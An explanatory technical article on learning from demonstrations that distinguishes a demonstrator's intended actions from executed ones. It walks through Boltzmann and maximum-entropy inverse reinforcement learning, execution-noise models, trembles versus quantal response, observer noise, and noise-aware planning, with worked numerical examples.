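# Separating intended from executed actions in learning from demonstrations

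## What a demonstration shows and what the demonstrator meant

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, is a family of methods in which a machine learns a skill from recordings of a demonstrator performing it. The demonstrator may be a person steering a robot arm, a driver or another computer program. The recordings contain only what the demonstrator did, which can differ from what the demonstrator intended because hands shake, controls overshoot and fingers land on the wrong key. One body of work deals with this by treating the intended action as a hidden variable and the recorded action as a copy of it with random errors, then inferring the intended action from the recorded one.

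Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, measured such a difference. An operator moved a small tabletop device, and a robot arm copied the motion at an adjustable scale to lower a disk onto a pole. The hole in the disk was 2 mm wider than the 13.6 mm pole. When the robot moved two centimetres for every centimetre of the operator's hand, the operator overshot the pole and swung back and forth around it, with a root-mean-square deviation of 6.5 mm sideways and 4.3 mm forwards. When the robot moved half as far as the hand, the approach was smooth and the deviation fell to 2.4 mm in both directions. The operator had the same goal at both settings, so the extra error came from the execution. It was large enough that, at the default scale, the operator got the disk onto the pole in only about 40% of attempts.

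People who teach robots make many errors of this sort. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares guiding a robot by hand, joystick and gesture, lists failed grasps, imprecise alignment of a probe, unnecessary corrections and unstable motion. It also lists final placements that people left out altogether. Unsteady control can't explain those omissions, so slips of execution are only one of several sources of bad demonstrations.

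### Policies, rewards and two ways to imitate

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward. A state s includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the arm, disk and pole. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state s′ once an action has taken effect in state s, and the reward r is a number that scores each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The standard theory has a single action at each step, which we write as a until we need to split it in two.

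A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to imitate. The learner receives pairs of states and recorded actions and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state, as in any other supervised learning problem. As Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets it out for continuous actions, the learner adjusts the parameters θ of a function μ(s, θ) to minimise the average squared distance between its output and the recorded action:

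(1/M) Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − μ(sⱼ, θ)‖²

where M is the number of recorded pairs. For discrete actions the learner instead makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under its policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy that earns a lot of it. A designer may prefer the inverse approach for tasks such as driving or walking. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that people perform such tasks easily but would struggle to specify them as a reward. The drawback is that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

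Both methods usually assume that the action the demonstrator chooses, the action the robot executes and the action recorded are the same. In Santana's account of data collection, the expert observes the state, chooses an action and makes the robot execute it, and the system stores the state with that action. Behavioural cloning also assumes that the data directly show the correct action for each state. In *VILD*, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) write that most imitation learning makes a similar assumption, that demonstrators execute actions that come directly from the optimal policy. This is false for the operator with the disk at nearly every moment of the alignment. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025), a paper on robot manipulation, reports that the learner picks up the noise as part of the behaviour to reproduce and ends up with a worse policy.

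### The standard allowance for imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has had a way of tolerating mistakes for a long time. In the Boltzmann model, people choose better actions more often than worse ones without always choosing the best:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b and makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β, called the rationality parameter, sets how strongly the demonstrator favors higher-value actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches one.

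Suppose three actions have values of 0, −1 and −5. With β = 1, their probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. With β = 2, they are about 88%, 12% and less than 0.01%. For every positive β, a serious mistake is less likely than a minor one, and it becomes even rarer relative to the minor one as β grows.

*Human irrationality* (2021) calls this the most popular stochastic model in reward inference, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats it as the standard account of human decisions when training AI systems on people's preferences. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same formula to entire demonstrations. They treat a demonstration as a choice of one path ζ (a sequence of states and actions) out of all the paths the person could have shown. If r(ζ) is the total reward along the path, then the probability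 of a candidate reward function, given the demonstration, is

P(r | ζ) ∝ P(r) × exp(β r(ζ)) / Σ_ζ′ exp(β r(ζ′))

where P(r) is how plausible the reward was beforehand and the sign ∝ means "proportional to". As β grows without limit, the inference hardens into a constraint: the only rewards left are those under which no other path beats the demonstrated one. Applied to the operator's overshoot, that constraint would throw out every reward on which going straight to the pole is better than swinging past it. With a moderate β such a reward stays in play, though the overshoot still counts against it.

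Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning arrives at a similar formula by another route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the concern that demonstrated behaviour is "prone to noise". They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the states, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and require the learner's behaviour to match the demonstrator's average feature counts. Many distributions over paths do so. Ziebart and colleagues pick the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, because any other would express a preference for which the data give no grounds. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is

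P(ζ) = exp(r(ζ)) / Z

with Z the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. There is no separate β here, since multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect.

The formula for paths and the formula for actions can give the same route different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-level Boltzmann model splits the probability evenly between the two roads at the first junction, so the two routes that share a road get 25% each and the third gets 50%. On recorded trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the maximum-entropy model's predictions matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action-level model and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. So most of the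 gain over the fastest-route model came from learning what drivers care about, and the form of the error model added a little.

The path formula needs repair when actions have uncertain outcomes. A lucky path with a high reward gets a high probability, as though the demonstrator could choose the luck as well as the action. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer describe as the most popular formulation in their 2022 primer, avoids this by scoring the randomness of each choice only on what the demonstrator knew at the time. The policy it assumes is

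π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))

V_soft(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_soft(s, a)

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)]

where E is the average over possible next states. V_soft is a softened version of the maximum over actions, so the recursion resembles ordinary planning with the hard maximum rounded off. In effect the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising. Gleave and Toyer explain that the bonus lets the algorithm treat poor actions as random mistakes, and when outcomes are certain (and the starting state fixed) the model reduces to the path formula above.

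In all of these models, the recorded action is the one the demonstrator chose, even if they chose badly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) accordingly describes Boltzmann rationality as a model of an inability to optimise the true reward. The operator with the disk knew where the pole was but was unable to carry out the action they intended.

### Splitting the action in two

The alternative keeps the choice and the event apart. Write a for the intended action, the one that the demonstrator chose and tried to carry out, and u for the executed action, the one that took place. Each time step then has two stages before the world moves on:

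state s → intended action a → executed action u → next state s′

The demonstrator looks at s and picks a, which noise turns into u. The next state, s′, depends on s and u, and on a only through u. The line above leaves out the direct arrow from s to s′. Tangkaratt and colleagues draw this as a network of circles, with the observed quantities (the states and u) shaded and a left blank. Their network also allows the noise to depend on the state and on which demonstrator is acting, so an amateur can be noisier than an expert even when both intend the same action.

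The distinction between intended and executed actions also appears outside robotics. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, apply it to darts players and baseball pitchers, where an observer can see the throw but not the intended target. In robot learning, *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) defines the executed action as an ideal action plus a structured disturbance that imitates human motor error.

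The blank circle is a latent variable, a quantity that belongs to the probabilistic model but not to the data. To infer it is to work out how probable each of its possible values is, given what the data do contain. The tool is Bayes' rule. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses it to locate a robot from unreliable sensors, where the unknown is a position and the evidence is a set of readings. Here the unknown is an intention and the evidence is an action:

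P(a | s, u) ∝ π(a | s) × P(u | s, a)

The first factor is the prior, the probability that the demonstrator would choose a in this state. The second is the likelihood, the probability that this choice would be executed as u.

An operator steers a robot with a left key and a right key. In a certain state, the operator means to go left nine times in ten, and one press in ten lands on the wrong key. If the recording shows right, the operator either meant right and hit it, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or meant left and slipped, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. These are equally likely, so the chance that the operator meant left is one half. If only one press in a hundred landed on the wrong key, that chance would drop to about 8%. At the one-in-ten error rate, the learner could mostly trust a recording that showed left, because the probability that the operator meant left would be nearly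 99%.

The probability that a recorded action was intended therefore depends on how unusual the action is and how often the demonstrator slips. The recordings don't include either quantity. The prior is the intended policy, which is what the learner has to find, and the slip rate is usually unknown too, so the learner has to estimate both from the same recordings.

### The two outputs at stake

In the two-key example, right is recorded in 0.09 + 0.09 = 18% of cases, whereas the operator meant right in 10%. Behavioural cloning skips the inference from recorded to intended action, so it reproduces the 18%, slips included. More generally, Tangkaratt and colleagues show that a learner which ignores the noise recovers the intended policy blurred by that noise, averaged over all the demonstrators who contributed.

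The recovered reward shifts as well. Suppose the task ends after one press, so that value and reward coincide, and the operator's choices follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The difference in reward between left and right is then the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for the intended presses, but log(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5, for the recorded ones. The learner underestimates how much the operator prefers left because it counts slips to the right as intended presses.

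For most uses of a robot, the intended behaviour is the better target. The robot may have no tremor, so copying a person's tremor would add an error it would not otherwise make. A reward that leaves out the demonstrator's slips also transfers better to a machine that makes different errors. The same reasoning applies to programs that learn from other programs. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees only a noisy expert and has to match the reward the expert would earn without the noise. Their main example is a language model that learns from a larger, occasionally mistaken one, and they also mention typos and small errors in human text as a source of noise.

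Discarding bad demonstrations is an easier remedy, and Yan and colleagues note that an operator can do this for the disk when collecting ordinary training data. It removes failed attempts but leaves the overshoots and oscillations in successful ones. The operator also could not use it when stepping in to correct a robot that had gone wrong, because nobody could reliably reproduce the failure for a second try.

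Some applications need the executed behaviour. A system that warns drivers of trouble ahead, one of the uses Ziebart and colleagues had in mind, has to predict the turn a driver will actually take, even if it is a wrong one. A darts coach needs to know both where a player aimed and where the dart landed, because a player who aims at the wrong part of the board should practise something different from one who aims well and misses.

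## The noise model and how it differs from other accounts of error

The two-key example described an operator's slips with one number, the chance of hitting the wrong key. In general, execution noise is a probability distribution p(u | s, a). It gives the chance of each executed action u when the demonstrator is in state s and intends a. Together with the intended policy π, it fixes how often each action turns up in the recordings:

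p(u | s) = ∫ π(a | s) p(u | s, a) da

If actions are discrete, the integral becomes a sum over a. Either way, each intended action a contributes to the frequency of u according to how often the demonstrator intends a and how often that intention results in u.

### From one action to a whole recording

A recording of T steps contains states as well as actions, and each new state depends on the previous state and the executed action. The probability of the whole recording is therefore

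p(s₁, u₁, …, s_T, u_T) = p(s₁) × Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, uₜ) × Πₜ ∫ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(uₜ | sₜ, aₜ) daₜ

where Π stands for a product over time steps. The middle factor describes how the world responds, and the last describes the demonstrator. Every quantity in the middle factor is in the recordings, so it takes the same value whatever policy and noise the learner is considering. A learner that compares candidates only by how well they fit can leave it out. A learner that derives the policy from a reward still needs the transition rule, because it has to work out what a planner would do under that reward.

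When several people contribute recordings, the noise distribution becomes p(u | s, a, k) for demonstrator k, but Tangkaratt and colleagues keep the intended policy the same for everyone. A shared policy may suit a skilled driver using an unfamiliar joystick, but it suits a beginner less well, because someone who doesn't know the task will also intend the wrong actions.

Bayes' rule turns the same two ingredients into the posterior, the distribution of the intended action given the recording:

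p(aₜ | sₜ, uₜ) = π(aₜ | sₜ) p(uₜ | sₜ, aₜ) / ∫ π(b | sₜ) p(uₜ | sₜ, b) db

Given the policy and the noise, the rest of the recording adds no information about aₜ, because the intention affects the future only through uₜ, which the learner has already seen. The learner can therefore treat each step separately, provided that the noise is independent from one step to the next.

Suppose that in some state the operator with the disk intends sideways movements that follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ², and that the hand adds bell-shaped noise with variance σ². The posterior is another bell curve, with mean

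(τ² u + σ² m) / (τ² + σ²)

This is a compromise between the recorded movement and the usual intention. If the operator usually intends to stay put (m = 0, τ = 2 mm), the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 4 mm, and the recording shows a movement of 6 mm, the best estimate of the intended movement is 1.2 mm. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 1.8 mm. With a steadier hand (σ = 1 mm), the estimate would be 4.8 mm.

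### Shapes of execution noise

The bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, is the usual choice for continuous actions. The executed action is u = a + ε, and

p(u | s, a) ∝ exp(−½ (u − a)ᵀ C⁻¹ (u − a))

The covariance matrix C sets how widely the errors spread along each axis and whether errors on different axes are correlated. Gaussian noise suits an unsteady hand, whose errors are the sum of many small, unrelated disturbances. Tangkaratt and colleagues estimate one C for each demonstrator and keep it the same in every state. They also write down a version in which C varies with the state, which could represent an operator who is steady in open space and shaky near the pole.

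A constant C has the further drawback that a nudge and a long sweep get errors of the same size. To imitate people more closely, Tangkaratt and colleagues generated some of their demonstrations with noise that grows with the action. For a one-dimensional action, their formula is

u ~ N(a, b(t) |a|)

where N(mean, variance) is a Gaussian and b(t) tends to rise as the demonstration goes on. An action four times as large has a typical error twice as large. This changes the inference, because a large intention explains a big miss more easily than a small one does. With b = 1, an executed action of 4 is about 18 times as probable when the demonstrator intended 7 as when they intended 1, though both miss by 3.

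Gaussian noise also copes badly with the occasional wild movement. The Laplace distribution makes such movements less surprising:

p(u | s, a) = Π_d (1 / 2c_d) exp(−|u_d − a_d| / c_d)

Here d runs over the components of the action and c_d sets the spread of each. Tangkaratt and colleagues suggest Laplace noise for demonstrators who tend to execute outliers. An error of more than five standard deviations occurs about once in 1.7 million actions under Gaussian noise and about once in 1,200 under Laplace noise. The Laplace model penalizes the absolute error between u and a instead of the squared error. A recorded action's influence on the estimated intention therefore stays the same at any distance from the estimate, whereas under Gaussian noise it grows with distance. This limits how far one sudden joystick movement can shift the estimate.

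None of these formulas makes sense for keys or menu items, since there is no "slightly left" between two buttons. The tremble is made for such cases. With probability 1 − η the intended action goes through, and with probability η an action drawn from a noise distribution ν takes its place:

p(u | s) = (1 − η) π(u | s) + η ν(u | s)

If ν is uniform, a draw from it sometimes matches the intended action, so η is larger than the rate of visible errors. The two-key operator, who hit the wrong key one time in ten, has η = 0.2. A uniform ν is convenient, but on a real keyboard a finger lands on a neighbouring key more often than on a distant one. A better description is a table that gives the probability of each executed key for each intended key.

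### What studies of movement found

Tangkaratt and colleagues base their Gaussian assumption, and their use of noise that grows, on a study of reaching, *The role of execution noise in movement variability* (van Beers, Haggard and Wolpert, 2004). People moved a hand they could not see towards visual targets, in a task designed to keep errors in locating the target and planning the movement small. In short reaches in 32 directions, the end points scattered up to twice as much in some directions as in others. In a second experiment, people reached different distances in one direction, and the longer reaches curved. The ellipses of scattered end points lined up roughly with the last part of the curve rather than with the straight line from start to finish.

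Noise in execution could account for these patterns, but noise in planning could not. In the best account, one part of the noise grew with the strength of the motor command, another part was independent of it, and the command's duration varied somewhat at random. A simple variance that includes the first two parts is σ₀² + c²a², which leaves some error even in the smallest movement. The dependence on direction is also evidence against a C with equal spread along every axis. But van Beers and colleagues were describing commands to muscles. A robot's log holds positions or joystick readings, which are recorded after the arm has distorted and smoothed the noise, so their formula may not apply to the log unchanged.

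Other work attributes more of the variability to stages before execution. *Neuromotor Noise, Error Tolerance and Velocity-Dependent Costs in Skilled Performance* cites brain recordings in which fluctuations during preparation accounted for half the variability in reach speed. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* puts the share from preparatory activity at 30% or more. *A sensory source for motor variation* examines primates following a moving target with their eyes, and attributes nearly 92% of the variance in those eye movements to misjudging the target's motion.

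These figures come from different tasks, so they don't directly contradict van Beers and colleagues, but they make the intended action harder to identify. If a person misjudges the target by a centimetre and then moves exactly where they meant to, the executed action equals the intended one. A learner may still attribute the miss to ε, which does little harm if such misjudgements are random and independent from step to step. "Execution noise" in a fitted model can therefore include errors of perception and planning as well as tremor.

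Assuming the wrong shape for the noise hurts performance, though the evidence doesn't establish by how much. Tangkaratt and colleagues fitted a constant Gaussian noise model to two sets of demonstrations, one with constant Gaussian noise and one with growing noise. On a simulated two-legged walker, the basic version of their method earned 2,132 points with the first set and 1,244 with the second. They attribute the drop to the mismatch. But the demonstrators also did worse in the second set, averaging about 1,260 points against 1,900, so poorer data could explain much of the drop.

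### Trembles and errors that depend on their cost

The tremble comes from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. It can include an absurd plan for a situation that never arises, because a plan that is never carried out doesn't affect the player's payoff. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, set out to exclude such equilibria. In his theory, players' hands tremble, so every move has some small chance of occurring and every plan has to make sense. That chance then shrinks towards zero. Selten needed mistakes to be possible but didn't need to say how common they were, whereas in learning from demonstrations, η is a real error rate that the learner has to estimate.

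*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) presents a model of mistakes that can be fitted to experimental data. Players choose according to relative expected utility, making better choices more often, and assume that other players do the same. In the most common version, each player follows the Boltzmann formula, with values that depend on everyone else's error rates. As the errors shrink, behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium, as it does with trembles. While errors remain, a simple tremble with uniform ν makes a ruinous error as likely as a trivial one, whereas quantal response makes the ruinous error less likely.

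Suppose an operator chooses among three actions in one state, and the recordings show them with frequencies 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The tremble model fits these frequencies exactly if the operator always intends the first action, η = 0.3 and ν is uniform. The first action then has probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and each of the others has probability 0.1. Under this account, every recording of the second or third action was a slip. The model doesn't specify how bad those actions are, so they might delay the operator by a second or wreck the robot.

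The Boltzmann model with β = 1 also fits exactly. Here the operator chose all three actions, and the ratio of 8 to 1 reveals their relative values:

Q(first) − Q(second) = ln(0.8 / 0.1) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08

The third action is worse than the first by the same amount. (With β = 2, the gap would be 1.04, because the frequencies determine only the product of β and the gap.) More recordings from this state cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both assign the same probability to every action.

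The choice of noise model still affects how a robot later acts. If a later job adds 3 points for taking the second action, a robot with the Boltzmann values will take it, because 3 is more than 2.08. Under the tremble model, nobody yet knows whether that is safe. The Boltzmann model also limits how bad a recorded action can be. With β = 1, an action that appears once in a thousand recordings can be at most ln 1000, or about 6.9 points, worse than the best one, even if it was a slip that nearly destroyed the machine.

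Comparing how often dangerous and harmless errors occur would separate the two explanations. Suppose an engineer knows from other evidence that the second action is 2.08 points worse than the first and the third is 5 points worse. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 then predicts frequencies of about 88%, 11% and 0.6%, while the tremble model still predicts 80%, 10% and 10%. In 200 recordings, the Boltzmann model would therefore predict about one dangerous error and the tremble model 20. The engineer needs the outside evidence because, without it, a learner using the Boltzmann model would see 20 dangerous errors and conclude that the third action was not so dangerous.

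An experimenter could also double the penalty for every error. The total error rate would then fall from 20% to 3% under the Boltzmann model, but stay at 20% under a fixed tremble. A dangerous key might attract few slips merely because it is far from the others. To guard against this confusion, the experimenter could swap what the second and third keys do without moving the keys.

Fitting behaviour well is weak evidence for either model unless researchers fix its assumptions in advance. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any game of the kind McKelvey and Palfrey studied, even under strong restrictions on the unobserved errors. Tests need extra assumptions, such as the exact Boltzmann formula with the same β across games. Such assumptions can also let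 researchers infer more than whether a model fits. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, gives axioms under which choices uniquely determine both a person's true utility and a separate function for how likely each option is to be chosen. The Boltzmann model is the special case in which Ke's measure of error-proneness is constant.

### Trembles in choices between gambles

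Economists have made a similar comparison using choices between gambles. In many experiments, people who chose between the same two gambles twice within a short time switched 15 to 30% of the time. In 1994 David Harless and Colin Camerer modelled such lapses as errors that occur at a constant rate, whatever the gambles. Later data showed that this was too simple for most situations. The main rival, the Fechner model, adds random noise to the difference in value between the two gambles, so errors are more common when the gambles are close in value. With one standard choice of noise, it is the Boltzmann model for two options.

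The Fechner model predicts that people will choose plainly worse options much more often than they do in experiments. Suppose one gamble pays £10 on heads and another pays £10.10 on heads, with nothing on tails for either. Their values are nearly equal, so the model can predict something close to a coin toss, but in practice people seldom pick the worse gamble. In such cases economists, unlike the robot engineer, have an independent way to know which choice is an error, because one option is plainly worse.

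Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, fitted the constant-error and Fechner models, and a third in which a person's preferences themselves vary from one choice to the next. They used two samples of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices between pairs of gambles. The best fit combined varying preferences with a tremble. The tremble accounts for choices of the worse gamble when every preference a person might have favours the better one. Varying preferences alone can never produce such a choice, so a single one in the data would rule out a model without the tremble. They also found that trembles became less frequent as people gained experience.

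The result favours a small tremble on top of some other source of variation. In a demonstration, the counterpart is to let the intended policy be Boltzmann and then add slips:

p(u | s) = (1 − η) exp(β Q(s, u)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)) + η ν(u | s)

An action's frequency can't fall below ην, however bad the action is. The drop in lapses with experience also suggests that a fixed η for a whole session is too rigid. However, choosing between gambles involves little motor skill, and a lapse of attention in that task is only loosely related to pressing the wrong key.

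Even a clear finding that costly errors are rarer would not prove that people choose their errors. People can take more care when more is at stake. Let ν be the distribution of actions of someone who takes no care, and suppose that moving to a more accurate distribution p costs effort equal to (1/β) Σ_u p(u) log(p(u)/ν(u)). A person who maximises expected value minus this effort ends up with

p(u) ∝ ν(u) exp(β Q(s, u))

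which is the Boltzmann model when ν is uniform. The errors are still slips, but the person has worked harder to prevent the expensive ones. Changing the stakes can therefore show whether errors depend on their cost. It can't show whether the operator chose the wrong key or missed the right one. For that an observer needs something else, such as whether the operator reverses the move at once.

### Wrong records and unpredictable surroundings

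A recording can also differ from the intended action because of an error in the recording. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) describes a robot that must learn a patrolling robot's route to slip past it. The learner stays hidden and mostly cannot see the patroller, so it listens. The sound gets louder as the patroller approaches, but background noise obscures the signal. Only the learner is uncertain, because the patroller knows where it is and executes the action it chose.

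Writing o for what the learner observes, the probability of a path and its observations is

p(s₁) × Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × Πₜ p(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ) × Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This resembles the likelihood for execution noise, except that the next state depends on the true action a rather than on the noisy action u. The observation o has no effect on the world.

The robot's next movement is evidence of what the operator meant if the log may be wrong, but not if the only possible error is a slip of the finger. Suppose the two-key operator, who means to go left nine times in ten, has a log entry that shows "right". If the log is accurate but the operator's finger slips one time in ten, the chance that they meant left is one half, and watching the robot go right does not change it. If the operator never slips but the log is wrong one time in ten, the chance again starts at one half. It rises to 95% if the robot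 then moves left, as it does after 95% of left commands and 5% of right ones.

Under observer error, the learner has to use later states to work out earlier actions. Shahryari and Doshi do this by averaging over whole paths. They reject picking the most probable state and action for each sound separately, because that ignores the patroller's policy and how the patroller can move. Large problems have too many paths to list, so they draw a sample. They also needed to follow the sound through each time step, since a single loudness reading suggests the patroller's distance but not its direction of travel.

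*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2021) uses the same structure for a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a person. Other workers sometimes block the camera, and the robot can mistake a blemished onion for a good one. The method assumes that the rate of such mistakes is known. This is a fairly modest assumption, because an engineer can show the camera onions of known quality and count the robot's mistakes. A person's slips are harder to measure because nobody has a labelled set of intentions.

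A better camera fixes observer error but not the errors caused by a demonstrator's shaky hand. Both problems can occur together, when a person slips and a poor sensor records the slip. The learner then has two layers of noise to undo, one between the intended action a and the executed action u, and another between u and the observation o.

Randomness in the environment enters later, in the transition distribution p(s′ | s, u). For example, an operator means to drive left and presses left, and the log records left, but a wheel skids and the robot goes straight. The intended, executed and recorded actions all agree, so the record is already a correct example of what to do in that state.

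Where the recorder sits decides which side of this line an error falls on. Suppose the operator's hand is steady and the robot's motors are loose, so that the motion u differs from the command a. If the log stores the motion, the learner has to infer the command. If it stores the command, the motor error can go into the transition rule:

p̃(s′ | s, a) = ∫ p(s′ | s, u) p(u | s, a) du

The physical error is the same, but the intended action is now in the data and the learner has nothing to infer.

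## Whether the demonstrator allows for their own noise, and what reward that implies

A driver who knows the steering is loose keeps further from the kerb than one who trusts it, even though both may want to park as close as possible. They differ in whether they plan for their own errors. A learner that mistakes one kind of driver for the other will draw the wrong conclusion about what the driver wants.

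A noise-aware demonstrator knows how large their errors tend to be and chooses the intended action with the best average result. In a single state s, they maximise

V(a, σ) = E[R(s, a + ε)]

where R(s, u) is the reward for executing u, σ is the standard deviation of the noise ε, and E is the average over that noise. A noise-unaware demonstrator plans as if ε were always zero, and so maximises R(s, a).

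### Stopping short of an edge

Suppose an operator pushes a part along a bench towards the edge. The reward is the distance x that the part travels, up to x = 1. If the part travels farther, it falls off and the reward is −3. The operator's noise is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2.

An operator unaware of their own noise aims at 1.0, where the reward is highest. Half the parts then fall and the rest stop at 0.9 on average, so the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.05. An aware operator aims at 0.8, the furthest aim from which no error sends a part over the edge, for an expected reward of 0.8. Aiming just 0.01 further would cut the expected reward to 0.71.

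Suppose a learner is given the size of the noise and a set of actions spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0. The noise averages zero, so the operator was aiming at 0.8. If the learner assumes the operator was unaware of the noise, it concludes that 0.8 is the best place to stop. If it assumes the operator allowed for the noise, it can place the highest reward at 1.0, with a drop in reward just beyond. A machine with no noise should stop at 1.0, and only the second assumption would lead the learner to send it there.

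The opposite mistake is worse. An unaware operator produces actions centred on 1.0, and a learner that assumes awareness puts the edge at 1.2.

| Operator | Learner assumes | Learner's best point | What a precise machine earns there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware, aims at 0.8 | aware | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Aware, aims at 0.8 | unaware | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unaware, aims at 1.0 | unaware | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unaware, aims at 1.0 | aware | 1.2 | −3 |

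The loss from wrongly assuming that the operator is unaware of their own noise is 0.2 here, compared with 4 from wrongly assuming that they are aware of it. An engineer who couldn't tell which kind of operator they had would therefore do better to assume unawareness. VILD, the method of Tangkaratt and colleagues, makes this assumption, since its intended policy is the one that would be optimal if execution were exact. In practice, the engineer can often tell from the recordings, because half of the unaware operator's parts fall on the floor.

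Even under the right assumption, the aware operator's aim shows where the edge is but not how bad it is to go over. With this noise, they would aim at 0.8 whether the reward for a fall was −3 or −300.

### Moving the noise into the world

The motor error of a loose robot can go into the transition rule, as the previous section explained. An aware demonstrator can treat their own hand in the same way. For tasks with several steps, Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024), in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*, write the value of intending a as

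Q_σ(s, a) = E[R(s, a + ε) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a + ε) max_b Q_σ(s′, b)]

The average applies to each term separately. In the second term it turns p into p̃, the transition rule that includes the motor error. Writing R̃(s, a) for the average reward E[R(s, a + ε)], we get

Q_σ(s, a) = R̃(s, a) + Σ_s′ p̃(s′ | s, a) max_b Q_σ(s′, b)

This is the ordinary planning equation, without discounting, for someone who always executes the action they intend but whose actions have less predictable results. A person who allows for their shaky hand therefore chooses exactly as a steady-handed person would if actions had those less predictable results.

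A learner can therefore run a standard inverse reinforcement learning method with p̃ in place of p, but it must first infer the intended actions, because the recordings contain the executed actions u. It must also distinguish R̃ from R. R̃ already includes the demonstrator's noise, so it describes how good each aim is for that person, and a machine with different noise needs R instead. On the bench, R̃ peaks at 0.8 and R peaks at 1.0.

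The equivalence does not hold for an unaware demonstrator, who plans with R and p but whose results follow R̃ and p̃. The formula also needs changing if part of the reward depends on the attempt, as with muscular effort, which depends on the command a person sends, whatever the arm then does. The planner should compute the effort penalty from the intended action a and average only the rest of the reward over the noise. Suppose the true effort penalty is ka² and the noise has variance c²a². A learner that instead computes the penalty from the executed action will model its average as k′(1 + c²)a², so to fit the same behaviour it has to make k′ smaller than k by a factor of 1 + c².

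In some tasks awareness makes no difference. If the loss is the squared distance from a goal g and the noise has a fixed variance σ², the expected loss is

E[(a + ε − g)²] = (a − g)² + σ²

The best aim is g for any σ. *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) proves the same for whole movements. If the mechanics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian with a fixed spread, the best average path doesn't depend on the noise. Aware and unaware demonstrators then behave alike on average, so the learner need not assume one or the other.

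This changes when errors grow with the action, as they tend to in people. With variance c²a², the expected loss is (a − g)² + c²a², and the best aim is

a = g / (1 + c²)

For c = 0.5, a person who allows for their own noise aims 20% short of the goal. A learner that assumes they ignore the noise would infer a goal that is 20% too close.

### Copying the aim or planning again

Once a learner has worked out the intention and the reward, it can use either. It can copy the intention and aim where the person aimed, or it can take the reward and plan again for its own noise. On the bench, with an aware operator and the edge correctly placed, the expected rewards are:

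| Machine's noise | Copies the aim of 0.8 | Plans again |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 1.0, aiming at 1.0 |
| ±0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9, aiming at 0.9 |
| ±0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8, aiming at 0.8 |
| ±0.4 | −0.23 | 0.6, aiming at 0.6 |

Copying works tolerably for a machine that is at least as steady as the person, but fails for a less steady one, which needs a wider margin than the person left. Planning again is better at every noise level except the person's own, where the two methods give the same result. But it relies on the learner locating the edge correctly, which depends on the assumption about whether the person allows for their own noise. Copying needs only the person's average intention, which is 0.8 under either assumption.

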